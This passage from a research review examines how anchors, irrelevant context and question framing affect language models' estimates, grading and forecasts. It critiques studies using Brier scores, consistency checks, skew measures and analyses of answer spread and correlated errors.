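| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 |

Gemini got five fewer answers right out of 576, which could be chance. Some small models also remain accurate on simpler material. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes on four-step deductions with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, whereas the larger DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65 per cent with 64 irrelevant rules.

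Models tolerate fewer irrelevant details in harder problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, increased the number of irrelevant statements in five-step arithmetic problems from one to fifteen. The share of GPT-4.1's solutions in which every step was correct fell from 26 to 2 per cent, and Grok-3-Beta's from 43 to 19. The accuracy of final answers fell less, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla maths problems with distractors, so the near-immunity of the best models in Zheng and colleagues' table doesn't extend to every model or language.

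Whole documents can distract a model too. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put random documents or unrelated chat histories in front of tasks from eleven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 62.5 with a random chat. Their headline figure, a drop of up to 80 per cent, needs more caution because it comes from a small model and from distractors that another model wrote to suit each question, which are closer to misleading evidence than to irrelevant text. The average is also a harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. The small model scored 0.8 per cent on one of the eleven tests, and with an ordinary average its drop is about 45 per cent.

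Most of these studies record whether an answer was right, not in which direction or by how much the wrong answers missed. The logic problems have no numerical scale on which an answer could move. A test for anchoring would need a high and a low version of the irrelevant number, as in the estimation studies. The distinction between anchoring and distraction matters in practice because averaging many answers reduces scattered errors but does not remove a shared bias towards one number.

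### When a judge should see the earlier score

An accurate earlier score can improve a model's judgement. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 health research papers that specialists had already scored from 1 to 4. Putting the specialists' rounded score in the prompt raised exact agreement with that score in all seven main settings, from 64 to 84 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B. Since the prompt contained the right answer, any pull towards it would have raised agreement. The same pull lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy when the labels in the compliance data were wrong.

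Preiss and Yang also supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, and the final score matched the supplied one in 32 per cent of cases. They conclude that the models do not simply copy it. The result also suggests the stronger conclusion that the supplied score often had no effect, because a model that ignored it and always gave the same paper the same whole-number score would match in 25 per cent of cases.

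The written reviews improved less than the scores. When a model had first scored a paper too high and the supplied score corrected it, the review covered only 24 per cent of the specialists' criticisms (counting partial coverage as half), compared with 20 per cent when the score stayed too high. An editor who read a corrected review would see the specialists' score but few of their reasons, and could easily mistake the review for an independent second opinion.

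Independence between graders matters because their errors partly cancel when their scores are averaged. Suppose two graders are each typically off by 0.6 points, for unrelated reasons. The average of their scores is then typically off by 0.42. If the second grader sees the first score and moves halfway towards it, the average is typically off by 0.47, and the gap between the two scores halves. The average is less accurate, but the closer agreement makes it look more reliable.

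Whether the judge should see an earlier score depends on the purpose of the new judgement. A compliance check, an appeal or a second review is meant to catch the first reader's mistakes, so the first verdict should stay out of the prompt. In a revision loop, the old score applies to a draft that has since changed. The criticisms behind it would be more useful, because the judge can check whether the new draft fixes the problems. If the aim is the best single estimate and the first grader has a known record, the earlier score is legitimate evidence. Even then, it is safer to have the judge score the text without seeing the earlier score and to combine the two afterwards. The operator can then choose the weight based on the first grader's record, instead of leaving it to the model.

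## How do anchors and frames affect forecasts?

Unlike an estimate of a known quantity, a forecast is made before anyone knows the answer. A figure in a forecasting prompt, such as a poll, a market price or the analysts' consensus on a company's earnings, may be the best evidence available, so the model can be right to give it a lot of weight. Once the outcome is known, researchers can check whether following the figure improved the forecast.

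### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for a forecast in the form of a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions.

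If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for the forecast's error. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance and an anchor pulls the forecast from 60 to 70 per cent. The expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25. The score on a single question varies far more than that depending on the outcome, so a study would need almost 400 such questions before the average loss in accuracy was twice its standard error. It is therefore much easier to show that an anchor moved a set of forecasts than that it made them less accurate.

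Testing models on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but the models may have learned those outcomes in training. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a check for this. One prompt gives American economic statistics for May 2005, forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the central bank's interest rate a year ahead. A second version keeps the statistics and the cut-off but moves the forecast date to long after the model's release. If a model followed the cut-off, its answers would have the same spread in both versions, but changing the date changed the spread for every model tested.

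If a model remembers how an event turned out, it could look more resistant to anchors in a test than it would be when forecasting future events. Known answers distorted Jhang's experiment in the same way.

### The crowd's forecast as an anchor

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, avoided the memory problem by using a live tournament that ran on the forecasting site Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 each of its 31 yes-no questions three times. The model first gave a range of probabilities, and the midpoint counted as its forecast. In the next message, they gave the model the human participants' median forecast and asked it to revise its own as it saw fit. The table shows the average Brier scores.

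| Model | First forecast | After seeing the crowd's median | Plain average of first forecast and crowd's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models became more accurate, so moving towards this anchor was mostly right. But neither revision was as accurate as a plain average of the two forecasts.

The average of the model's and the crowd's forecasts is hard to beat because its squared error is always lower than the mean of their squared errors, unless the two forecasts are the same. If the model forecasts 80 per cent, the crowd forecasts 40 per cent and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.20. The average forecast of 60 per cent has a squared error of 0.16. A model could still beat the average by identifying when the crowd was likely to be right, but these two models apparently couldn't.

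Schoenegger and colleagues report that the revisions were significantly worse than the average (p = .011 for GPT-4 and .001 for Claude 2). The test was exploratory and treated each model's 93 forecasts as independent, although they came from three runs on the same 31 events. If the second and third runs added no information, the t statistics would fall from 2.6 to about 1.5 for GPT-4 and from 3.5 to about 2.0 for Claude 2. The evidence is therefore suggestive for GPT-4 and somewhat stronger for Claude 2.

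The models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd's median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. These correlations don't measure how much weight the models gave the median, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way towards it and one that always moved nine tenths would both have a correlation of 1. When the median fell inside the models' forecast ranges, the ranges narrowed from 17.8 to 14.2 points for GPT-4 and from 11.7 to 8.3 for Claude 2.

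The experiment used only real medians, and the prompt told the models that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd. The forecasts may have improved because the models updated sensibly, or because they tend to agree with any figure the user supplies and these figures happened to be good. A condition with an invented median would have shown whether the models could tell a good anchor from a bad one.

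### A market price, a chart and the news

People on a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on a $1 contract implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) had models predict prices up to a week ahead on 111 Polymarket markets about Ukraine. Sixty-five were about whether one side would control a given place by a given date, and the other 46 were about diplomacy.

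Every prompt gave the current price. Some added a chart of past prices, some added English-language news, and some added both, plus a war map and comments by traders. A final version also included Ukrainian military sources. The benchmark was a forecast that the price would not change, which is equivalent to an anchoring index of 1 on the current price. The table shows how much larger or smaller the models' average errors were than the benchmark's for week-ahead forecasts in the territorial markets. Negative figures mean the models had smaller errors.

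| Model | Price only (%) | Price and chart (%) | Price and English news (%) | All English material (%) | All English and Ukrainian material (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3 | −4.9 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5 | +2.3 | +5.9 | +15.5 | +12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9 | +5.6 | +16.9 | +19.4 | +15.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini would have done better in every condition by repeating the price they had been given. Full anchoring was close to the best available policy here, although it would be a gross error with a random number.

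All three models made larger errors with the full English package than with the price-only version. The news by itself raised the error by 2.4 to 4.0 percentage points over the price-only version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rose another 9.6 points with the full package, but the experiment doesn't show whether the map, the comments or the combination caused this rise. None of the increases from the price-only version to the full package was significant after correction for multiple tests. The agreement between the three models gives some support for an effect, but they all forecast the same 65 markets.

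There is better evidence that the English material shifted forecasts towards Russian capture. Given the price alone, the models overestimated the chance of Russian capture by an average of 2.0 points, measured against the later market price. Given all the English material, they overestimated it by 3.4 points. The shift was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.4 points) and GPT-5-mini (1.4), but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.5). This bias accounts for only 2 to 9 per cent of the mean squared error, because a bias of a few points is very small when squared.

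Khandoga and colleagues put most weight on a different result, that when the English material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64 to 72 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent they expected from chance. That baseline is too low. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets ended in a yes, so most of the prices had to fall towards zero at some point, and an upward push on a falling price will usually be wrong whatever causes it. The same objection applies to their control, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data ran past the outcomes. Its upward pushes were wrong 72 per cent of the time, which they read as proof that the fault lies in the text. A fairer test would compare the pushes with random upward changes on the same markets and dates.

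In the diplomatic markets, adding the English material didn't make forecasts worse and slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so longer prompts aren't always harmful. Adding Ukrainian sources reduced all three models' lean towards predicting capture by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Khandoga and colleagues found that the models' reasoning discussed what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and never considered the equivalent for Ukraine. They attribute this to the framing of the conflict in English, but it is doubtful that this is a framing effect. Questions about whether Russia will capture a town would produce some of the imbalance by themselves. The articles given to the models also carried facts as well as a tone, and they came mostly from American outlets, with no Ukrainian-language analysis among them. Isolating the effect of wording would require rewriting the same articles in different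 language while keeping the facts the same.

### Forecasts from past returns

A series of past values contains many possible anchors, and the latest is the most prominent. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks over twelve weeks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. They did this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on a forecasting site.

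They then estimated how much each past week counted in the rankings. For GPT-4o, the latest week had more than ten times the weight of the week before it, compared with about three times for the human contestants. The weights were positive, so stocks that had just risen ranked higher. In reality, recent price movements tended to reverse, so the rankings were slightly skewed in the wrong direction. The pattern was the same in simulated contests set after the model's training data ended, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation.

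Relying on recent data is reasonable when things tend to continue as they were, as many do, but it is a mistake to do so regardless of the kind of series. Chen and colleagues tested for this mistake by describing the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, and the weights barely changed. They also simulated stock market returns in which good months tended to follow either good months or bad ones, and asked for the market's direction over the next six months. GPT-4o's weight on the latest month was 6.6 when the correlation between neighbouring months was 0.9, and 5.9 when it was −0.9.

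The right weights differ widely. With a correlation of 0.9, an extra 1 per cent in the latest month adds 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶ = 4.2 per cent to the expected total for the next six. With a correlation of −0.9, the terms alternate in sign, and the same extra 1 per cent lowers the total by about 0.2 per cent. These units are not those of the regression weights, but the weights should still have changed sign. GPT-4o instead used the latest figure in nearly the same way whether the correlation was positive, negative or zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts when the researchers gave them the real market data, and the most effective of four added instructions only cut the weight on the latest month by about a third.

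GPT-4o was also too optimistic about individual stocks. Given up to ten years of monthly returns, it forecast an average return of 2.0 per cent for the next month. The average in the data was 1.38 per cent, and the stocks went on to return 1.12 per cent. The ranges it gave should have contained the result 80 per cent of the time but did so 69 per cent of the time. Ranges set at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have contained it 78 per cent of the time. In an earlier survey, company finance chiefs gave ranges for the whole market, a different task, and these contained the result 36 per cent of the time.

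One of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues is a proper test of framing because it presents the same information in two ways. For example, a price that goes from 100 to 110 to 99 has returns of +10 and −10 per cent. GPT-4o gave more optimistic forecasts when shown a chart of returns than when shown a chart of prices. People in the original experiment had shown the opposite effect, so a user who relied on the human result to correct GPT-4o's forecast would have adjusted it in the wrong direction. Asking for the future price instead of the future return made little difference. Some of the gap between the charts could be due to misreading, since a model may not read a bar chart and a line chart equally well.

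### An event and its negation

The simplest way to reword a forecasting question is to ask whether something will fail to happen instead of whether it will happen. Schoenegger and colleagues found a hint that this matters. Across twelve models, the average forecast was 57 per cent, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 per cent) happened. The researchers suggest that the models tend to favour "yes", like people who agree with survey questions regardless of content. With only 31 events, the gap could also be due to chance.

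Asking a model for the probability of both an event and its negation can reveal errors before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and, in a separate conversation, gives its negation 45 per cent. These add up to 115 per cent, so at least one answer must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of inconsistency by calculating how much a trader could earn from it.

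The first answer puts the event at 0.70. The second implies 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Treat these as prices in two markets, and let a trader move both to a single value p. Under the payment rule in the study, moving the price of whatever turns out to be true from a to p earns ln(p) − ln(a). The trader's combined profit is

if the event happens: ln(p ÷ 0.70) + ln(p ÷ 0.55)

if it doesn't: ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.30) + ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.45)

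The first line increases with p and the second decreases, so the trader's guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal:

p² ÷ 0.385 = (1 − p)² ÷ 0.135

p ÷ (1 − p) = √(0.385 ÷ 0.135) = 1.69

p = 0.628

The single probability implied by the two answers is therefore about 63 per cent, close to their ordinary midpoint of 62.5. Putting 0.628 into either profit line gives 0.024, and this is the violation score. For any forecast F of the event and G of its negation, the same steps lead to

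violation = −2 ln[√(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G)]

The score is 0 when F and G add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if it scores 0.01 or more, which is about the score for answers of 50 and 60 per cent. The example scores well above that threshold.

The logarithms make the score stricter near 0 and 100 per cent. Answers of 89 and 1 per cent also add up to ten points less than 100, but they score 0.057. The first answer implies that the negation has an 11 per cent chance, while the second puts it at 1 per cent, a difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer.

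OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of question pairs built from forecasting sites and 52 per cent of those built from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question paraphrased the first instead of negating it, at 56 and 53 per cent. Random variation may account for much of both sets of failures, but the published results include no repeats of an identical question for comparison.

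More consistent forecasters are sometimes more accurate. In a comparison of forecasters built on eight models, those with more violations on the negation check tended to have worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites (a correlation of 0.60). On the news questions the correlation was −0.36, so forecasters with more violations tended to have better scores. A check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the same two sets of questions. It tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both.

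A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the negation check by answering 50 per cent to every question. Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking related questions and replacing the answers with the implied consistent value, as in the example above. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate.

### Newer models and the meaning of "optimism"

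Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, applied the same idea to 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, online shops and exercise routines. In separate prompts, the model estimates the chance of success and the chance of failure. Their measure is

skew = estimate for success − (100 − estimate for failure)

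In one pair, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 per cent chance of passing an exam and a 20 per cent chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80 per cent chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8 points. Averaged over all the scenarios, fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew. All sixteen averages were clearly different from zero.

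Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic, but the formula doesn't support those names. The skew equals the estimate for success plus the estimate for failure minus 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change it. A model that gives success 90 per cent and failure 10 has a skew of 0, even though it rates success as very likely. If a model gives success 70 per cent and failure 15, its skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic, although its two answers put the chance of success at 70 and 85 per cent.

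Their breakdown for six models shows how much this matters. The last column, calculated for this report, averages the estimate for success with the chance of success implied by the estimate for failure.

| Model | Average estimate, success (%) | Average estimate, failure (%) | Skew | Implied chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
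| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Claude Haiku's skew comes entirely from high estimates of failure, so "optimistic" is an odd label for it. Claude Sonnet, which is labelled pessimistic, implies about the same chance of success as Haiku and Gemini Pro. The implied chance of success hardly differs across the six models, and since the scenarios have no true answers, nobody can say whether 46 or 51 per cent is too high. Cho and Koshiyama notice part of the problem and describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both estimates, but they still use the optimism label.

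The benchmark shows that most of the tested models give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, while the two larger Claude models give too little. This framing effect skews the forecast for anyone who asks only one version of the question. A manager who asks GPT-5.4-mini whether a product launch will fail gets, on average, a probability of failure about 13 points higher than the one implied by asking whether it will succeed.

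These results also allow a rough comparison with o1-mini. In the middle of the scale, a pair fails the check used by Paleka and colleagues if its total misses 100 by about ten points. If the skews of each model's 60 pairs follow a bell curve, GPT-5.4 would miss by that much on about half of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 23 per cent. The comparison favours the newer models, because Cho and Koshiyama averaged at least five runs before comparing the answers, which removes much of the random variation. The scenarios were also invented, so the figures show some progress at best.

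Post-training can raise or lower the skew. In five pairs of Qwen models, the version trained for conversation had a skew 6 to 16 points lower than the version trained only to predict text. In four pairs of Llama models, it was 15 to 41 points higher. A warning about optimism in the system prompt lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5 to 46.0. The skew adds two estimates together, so if both fell by the same amount, the skew of 10 would drop by about 7 points. Cho and Koshiyama instead equate the change in the average estimate with about a third of the skew.

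The same models gave very different totals when asked for advice. In a pilot with ten scenarios, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six had negative skews. The lowest was −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, whose two ratings added up to about 30 rather than 100, so it recommended neither option strongly. Low ratings for both options can be consistent, because a person can have weak reasons for each, but they mean that a skew measured on probabilities won't carry over to recommendations.

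### Stated base rates and one added sentence

The average skew was 0.00 on 15 control items in which the scenario stated a base rate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25 per cent of applicants, or described a calculable chance, such as drawing a heart from a pack of cards. Every model gave the right figure and its complement. The models can evidently subtract from 100, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their inconsistency elsewhere.

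Cho and Koshiyama describe this as anchoring that removes a bias. It at least removes the inconsistency, but agreement between the two answers doesn't show the user whether the rate in the prompt was right. If the prompt gave an outdated admission rate of 25 per cent when the true rate had risen to 40, the model would presumably still give consistent answers of 25 and 75. That error would add an average of 0.15² = 0.0225 to the Brier score of each forecast, more than twice as much as a ten-point error would add.

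In another test, Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to the scenario. A favourable sentence raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Estimates under the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

They count this as susceptibility to narrative, but the sentences contain evidence. In one, the student has already answered several practice questions correctly. By Bayes' rule, a rise from 50 to 64 per cent is right if students who go on to pass are 1.8 times as likely to fit that description as students who fail, which seems plausible. In another, the student only has a clearer sense of the exam format, which justifies a much smaller rise. Without an independent judgement of how much each sentence should change the forecast, a shift of 14 points could be too large, too small or about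 right.

A separate set of questions avoids that difficulty by testing only the direction in which estimates move. The questions add evidence in four steps that all point the same way, so each step should move the estimate further in that direction, however strong or weak the evidence is. The five models with complete results, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, moved their estimates the wrong way in 28 to 33 per cent of the comparisons.

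## What happens to the spread of answers and to outliers?

An anchor can move the centre of a set of answers, narrow the spread around it, or both. Answers with a narrower spread may be no closer to the truth, even though they look more reliable because they agree and few of them are absurd.

### Three kinds of spread

A researcher can give one model the same prompt many times and record how much the answers vary. She can also give the same prompt to several models with different training, or give one model several versions of the prompt that differ in wording, layout or supporting documents.

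The spread of answers across runs, across models and across prompts can change independently. If one model always prices a watch at $200 and another always at $260, neither varies between runs, but their prices differ by $60. The three models that never changed their price in the smartwatch experiment might have given a different price under another wording.

A shared anchor tends to narrow the spread of answers, while anchors that differ between users widen it. With an anchoring index of 0.3, users whose prompts contain figures between 100 and 500 would get estimates up to 120 units apart because of the anchors alone.

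### How a narrower spread can make an average worse

Suppose ten forecasts of a quantity are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected squared error is 10² = 100 for one forecast and 100 ÷ 10 = 10 for their average. Now suppose a shared anchor cuts the standard deviation to 4 but shifts every forecast by 8. Averaging leaves the shift untouched:

expected squared error of the average = 8² + 4² ÷ 10 = 65.6

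| | No anchor | Shared anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of every forecast | 0 | 8 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 4 |
| Expected squared error, one forecast | 100 | 80 |
| Forecasts that miss by more than 20 (bell curve) | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Expected squared error, average of ten | 10 | 65.6 |

The anchor improves a single forecast if the shift is below about 9.2, but it improves the average of ten only if the shift is below 2.9. Anyone who checked these forecasts one at a time, or counted the outliers, would conclude that the anchor helped.

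Whether a study finds outliers also depends on how it defines them. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) flags simulated survey scores that lie more than three median absolute deviations from the median (one such deviation is the typical distance of a score from the median). Its rationale is that artificially low variability would leave no outliers. But this cutoff scales with the spread of the scores. If every score moved halfway to the median, the cutoff would halve too, and the rule would flag the same scores. Detecting a narrower spread requires a fixed reference, such as the range of human answers.

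### Earnings forecasts and the analysts' range

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) use such a yardstick in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. They prompted 13 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to forecast companies' next-quarter earnings per share. In the main comparison, each prompt contained the management's commentary from the latest quarterly report, the company's rank on measures such as revenue and debt, and a summary of the forecasts analysts made before the report came out.

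In the direct version, the models gave a forecast. In the version that Wang and colleagues call consensus-anchored, they gave an adjustment of at most 3 in either direction, which software added to the analysts' mean. Both prompts included the mean, so the comparison tests the effect of making the answer start from it, not the effect of seeing it. The consensus-anchored prompt also included an instruction to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the filing gave strong evidence for a change.

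A forecast counts as inside the range if it lies between the analysts' lowest and highest forecasts. Its percentile is the share of analysts whose forecasts were equal to or below it.

| Measure | Direct forecast | Adjustment to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average percentile, all models | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Average percentile, lowest and highest model | 36.6 to 49.3 | 29.5 to 75.3 |

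The direct forecasts look well centred on average, but 35.0 per cent of them fell below the analysts' range and 23.9 per cent above it. Starting from the consensus brought many of these inside the range. Part of that gain is automatic, because the consensus is a mean and a mean always lies between the lowest and highest values. A model that ignored the filing and made no adjustment to the consensus would land inside the range 100 per cent of the time. In about two fifths of cases, the models adjusted the mean by enough to leave the range.

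The mean absolute error against the reported earnings rose by 10.798, but Wang and colleagues don't give a unit. If the figure is in dollars, it can't describe a typical forecast. An adjustment of at most 3 can add no more than $3 to the error of the consensus, so the consensus would have to miss by at least $7.80 on average, which is more than most companies earn per share in a quarter. A few cases with a very wrong consensus could produce such an average, because a model can disregard an implausible consensus when it forecasts directly but has to stay close to it when it can only make a small adjustment.

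The comparison with individual analysts also suggests that the typical forecast changed less than the mean error implies. The models beat the median analyst 1.2 percentage points more often, which is indistinguishable from no change, but they beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often. That drop is a natural result of staying near the consensus. If three analysts forecast $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 and the company reports $1.30, no forecast inside their range can beat the best of them.

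With direct forecasts, the strongest models beat the median analyst in 40 to 43 per cent of cases. When the models adjusted the consensus instead, only Llama-Fin-8B, one of five models specialised for finance, beat the median analyst in more than half of cases (52.5 per cent). The average gain of 1.2 points has a t statistic of 0.64. Across 13 models, this implies that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so some models gained noticeably and others lost. The p-values match tests that treat the 13 models as the sample, so they reflect how consistent the models were with each other, but not how much the results depend on the choice of companies.

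Wang and colleagues conclude from the wider range of percentiles that a common anchor did not make the models behave alike. But percentiles magnify small differences when analysts agree closely. If ten analysts' forecasts are spaced one cent apart, a three-cent adjustment moves a model's forecast by 30 percentile points. The models' forecasts could therefore have moved closer together in dollars while their percentiles moved apart. Each model answered once per case at temperature 0, so the study did not measure spread over repeated runs.

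### Spread over repeated runs

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) measured the spread of answers. They asked each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.8, with one hint in the control prompt. For 54 questions, the hint was relevant, such as last Sunday's temperature for a question about next Sunday's. They classed the hint as irrelevant for the other eight, one of which gave a forum's number of subscribers and asked how many upvotes a post there would get.

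| Model | Relevant hint: questions with a standard deviation of zero | Irrelevant hint: questions with a standard deviation of zero | Irrelevant hint: lowest and highest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44 of 54 | 0 of 8 | 16 to 8,200 |
| GPT-4o | 34 of 54 | 0 of 8 | 6 to 4,635 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 of 54 | 0 of 8 | 4 to 13.9 million |

The sizes in the last column can't be compared between questions because the units differ, but the zeros are easier to interpret. In the temperature example, the hint was last week's figure of 68°F, and GPT-4's average answer was also 68, so it repeated the hint every time, which is a sensible guess for the weather. The irrelevant hints offered no such default, and the answers varied. Lou and Sun take this as a sign that the models didn't blindly copy whatever number they saw.

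The table doesn't establish that an irrelevant hint widens the spread. The eight questions differed from the other 54, and upvotes are probably harder to guess than the weather. There was also no condition without a hint, so the contrast could come from the questions alone.

Lou and Sun's expert hints allow a cleaner comparison, because the question stays the same. On two questions, GPT-4o's answers had standard deviations of about 77,000 and 1.2 million with only the first hint. When Lou and Sun added one of two experts' predictions, the average answers under the two experts differed by exactly as much as the predictions did (150,000 on one question and 800,505 on the other), with p-values of zero. This implies that GPT-4o repeated the expert's number in every run, so its answers no longer varied.

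Elsewhere the centre moved and the spread hardly changed. In one version of the task in *Anchors in the Machine*, the expected answer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, rose from 39.7 under the low anchor to 44.6 under the high one, while the width of its 95 per cent interval went from 14.2 points to 14.0. GPT-4.1 gave one text a score of 5 with near-certainty, and a score of 4 with near-certainty when the text had a failed attempt on record.

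A reference value can also make a model's answers steadier and better. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) used the model's own previous forecast as this value. They recorded search results every two days for 150 prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026, then replayed them to models as if the events had not yet happened. Without any memory, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its forecast by an average of 8.4 percentage points from one recording to the next. When the prompt included its previous forecast and reasons, the average change fell to 4.9 points, and the average Brier score improved slightly, from 0.237 to 0.232. Adding the model's own running notes lowered the change to 4.5 points and the Brier score to 0.228, a significant improvement over no memory. The benefit depends on the earlier forecast being reasonable. Before one decision by Norway's central bank, four models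 kept lowering their forecasts because their notes focused on falling inflation, but the bank raised rates.

### Agreement without accuracy

Other models' answers can also serve as anchors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions that require rough numerical estimates. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the answer was wrong by a factor of ten.

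In one test, five copies of a model answered, saw each other's answers and revised twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93 per cent, from 0.211 to 0.014, but the team's error fell only from 2.251 to 2.233. In a second set of runs, the spread rose from 0.221 to 0.427 among copies that revised after seeing only their own answer. Their error fell by 0.029, compared with 0.021 for copies that saw their teammates' answers. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models more than quadrupled the spread but barely changed the error.

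Fortuna and Bertalanič explain this by splitting the error into parts. For the average of N answers from one model,

expected squared error = (overall bias)² + variance of the model's average error between questions + (variance between runs) ÷ N

Adding more answers reduces only the last term. In the worked example above, the part that remains came from the shift of 8. In this experiment, differences between questions in the model's average error made up 91 per cent of the variance for the median model. Teams of thirty therefore improved on a single answer by only 1.7 per cent, whereas teams whose answers were unbiased on every question would have improved by 74 to 79 per cent. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off. Because of a software fault, some teams also saw garbled versions of their teammates' numbers, but leaving those teams out didn't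 change the result.

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents also find that the answers vary too little. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes this as a consistent finding in the field, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulated samples matched human averages but had too little variance. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with human answers from an unpublished 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well, but for the quantity bought, none came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that used the pooled human answers for every condition.

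Collecting more simulated answers can narrow the confidence interval around a wrong value. In an example from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), 40 per cent of the real population would say yes, but 60 per cent of the simulated respondents do. With 100 simulated answers, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, and more answers narrow it further around 60 per cent. None of these survey results comes from adding or removing a reference value. Answers can be too alike without any anchor in the prompt, so a narrow spread alone isn't evidence of anchoring.

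### Correlated errors across models

Asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved yes-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. A standard formula converts a correlation r among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

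equivalent number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this gives 1.18.

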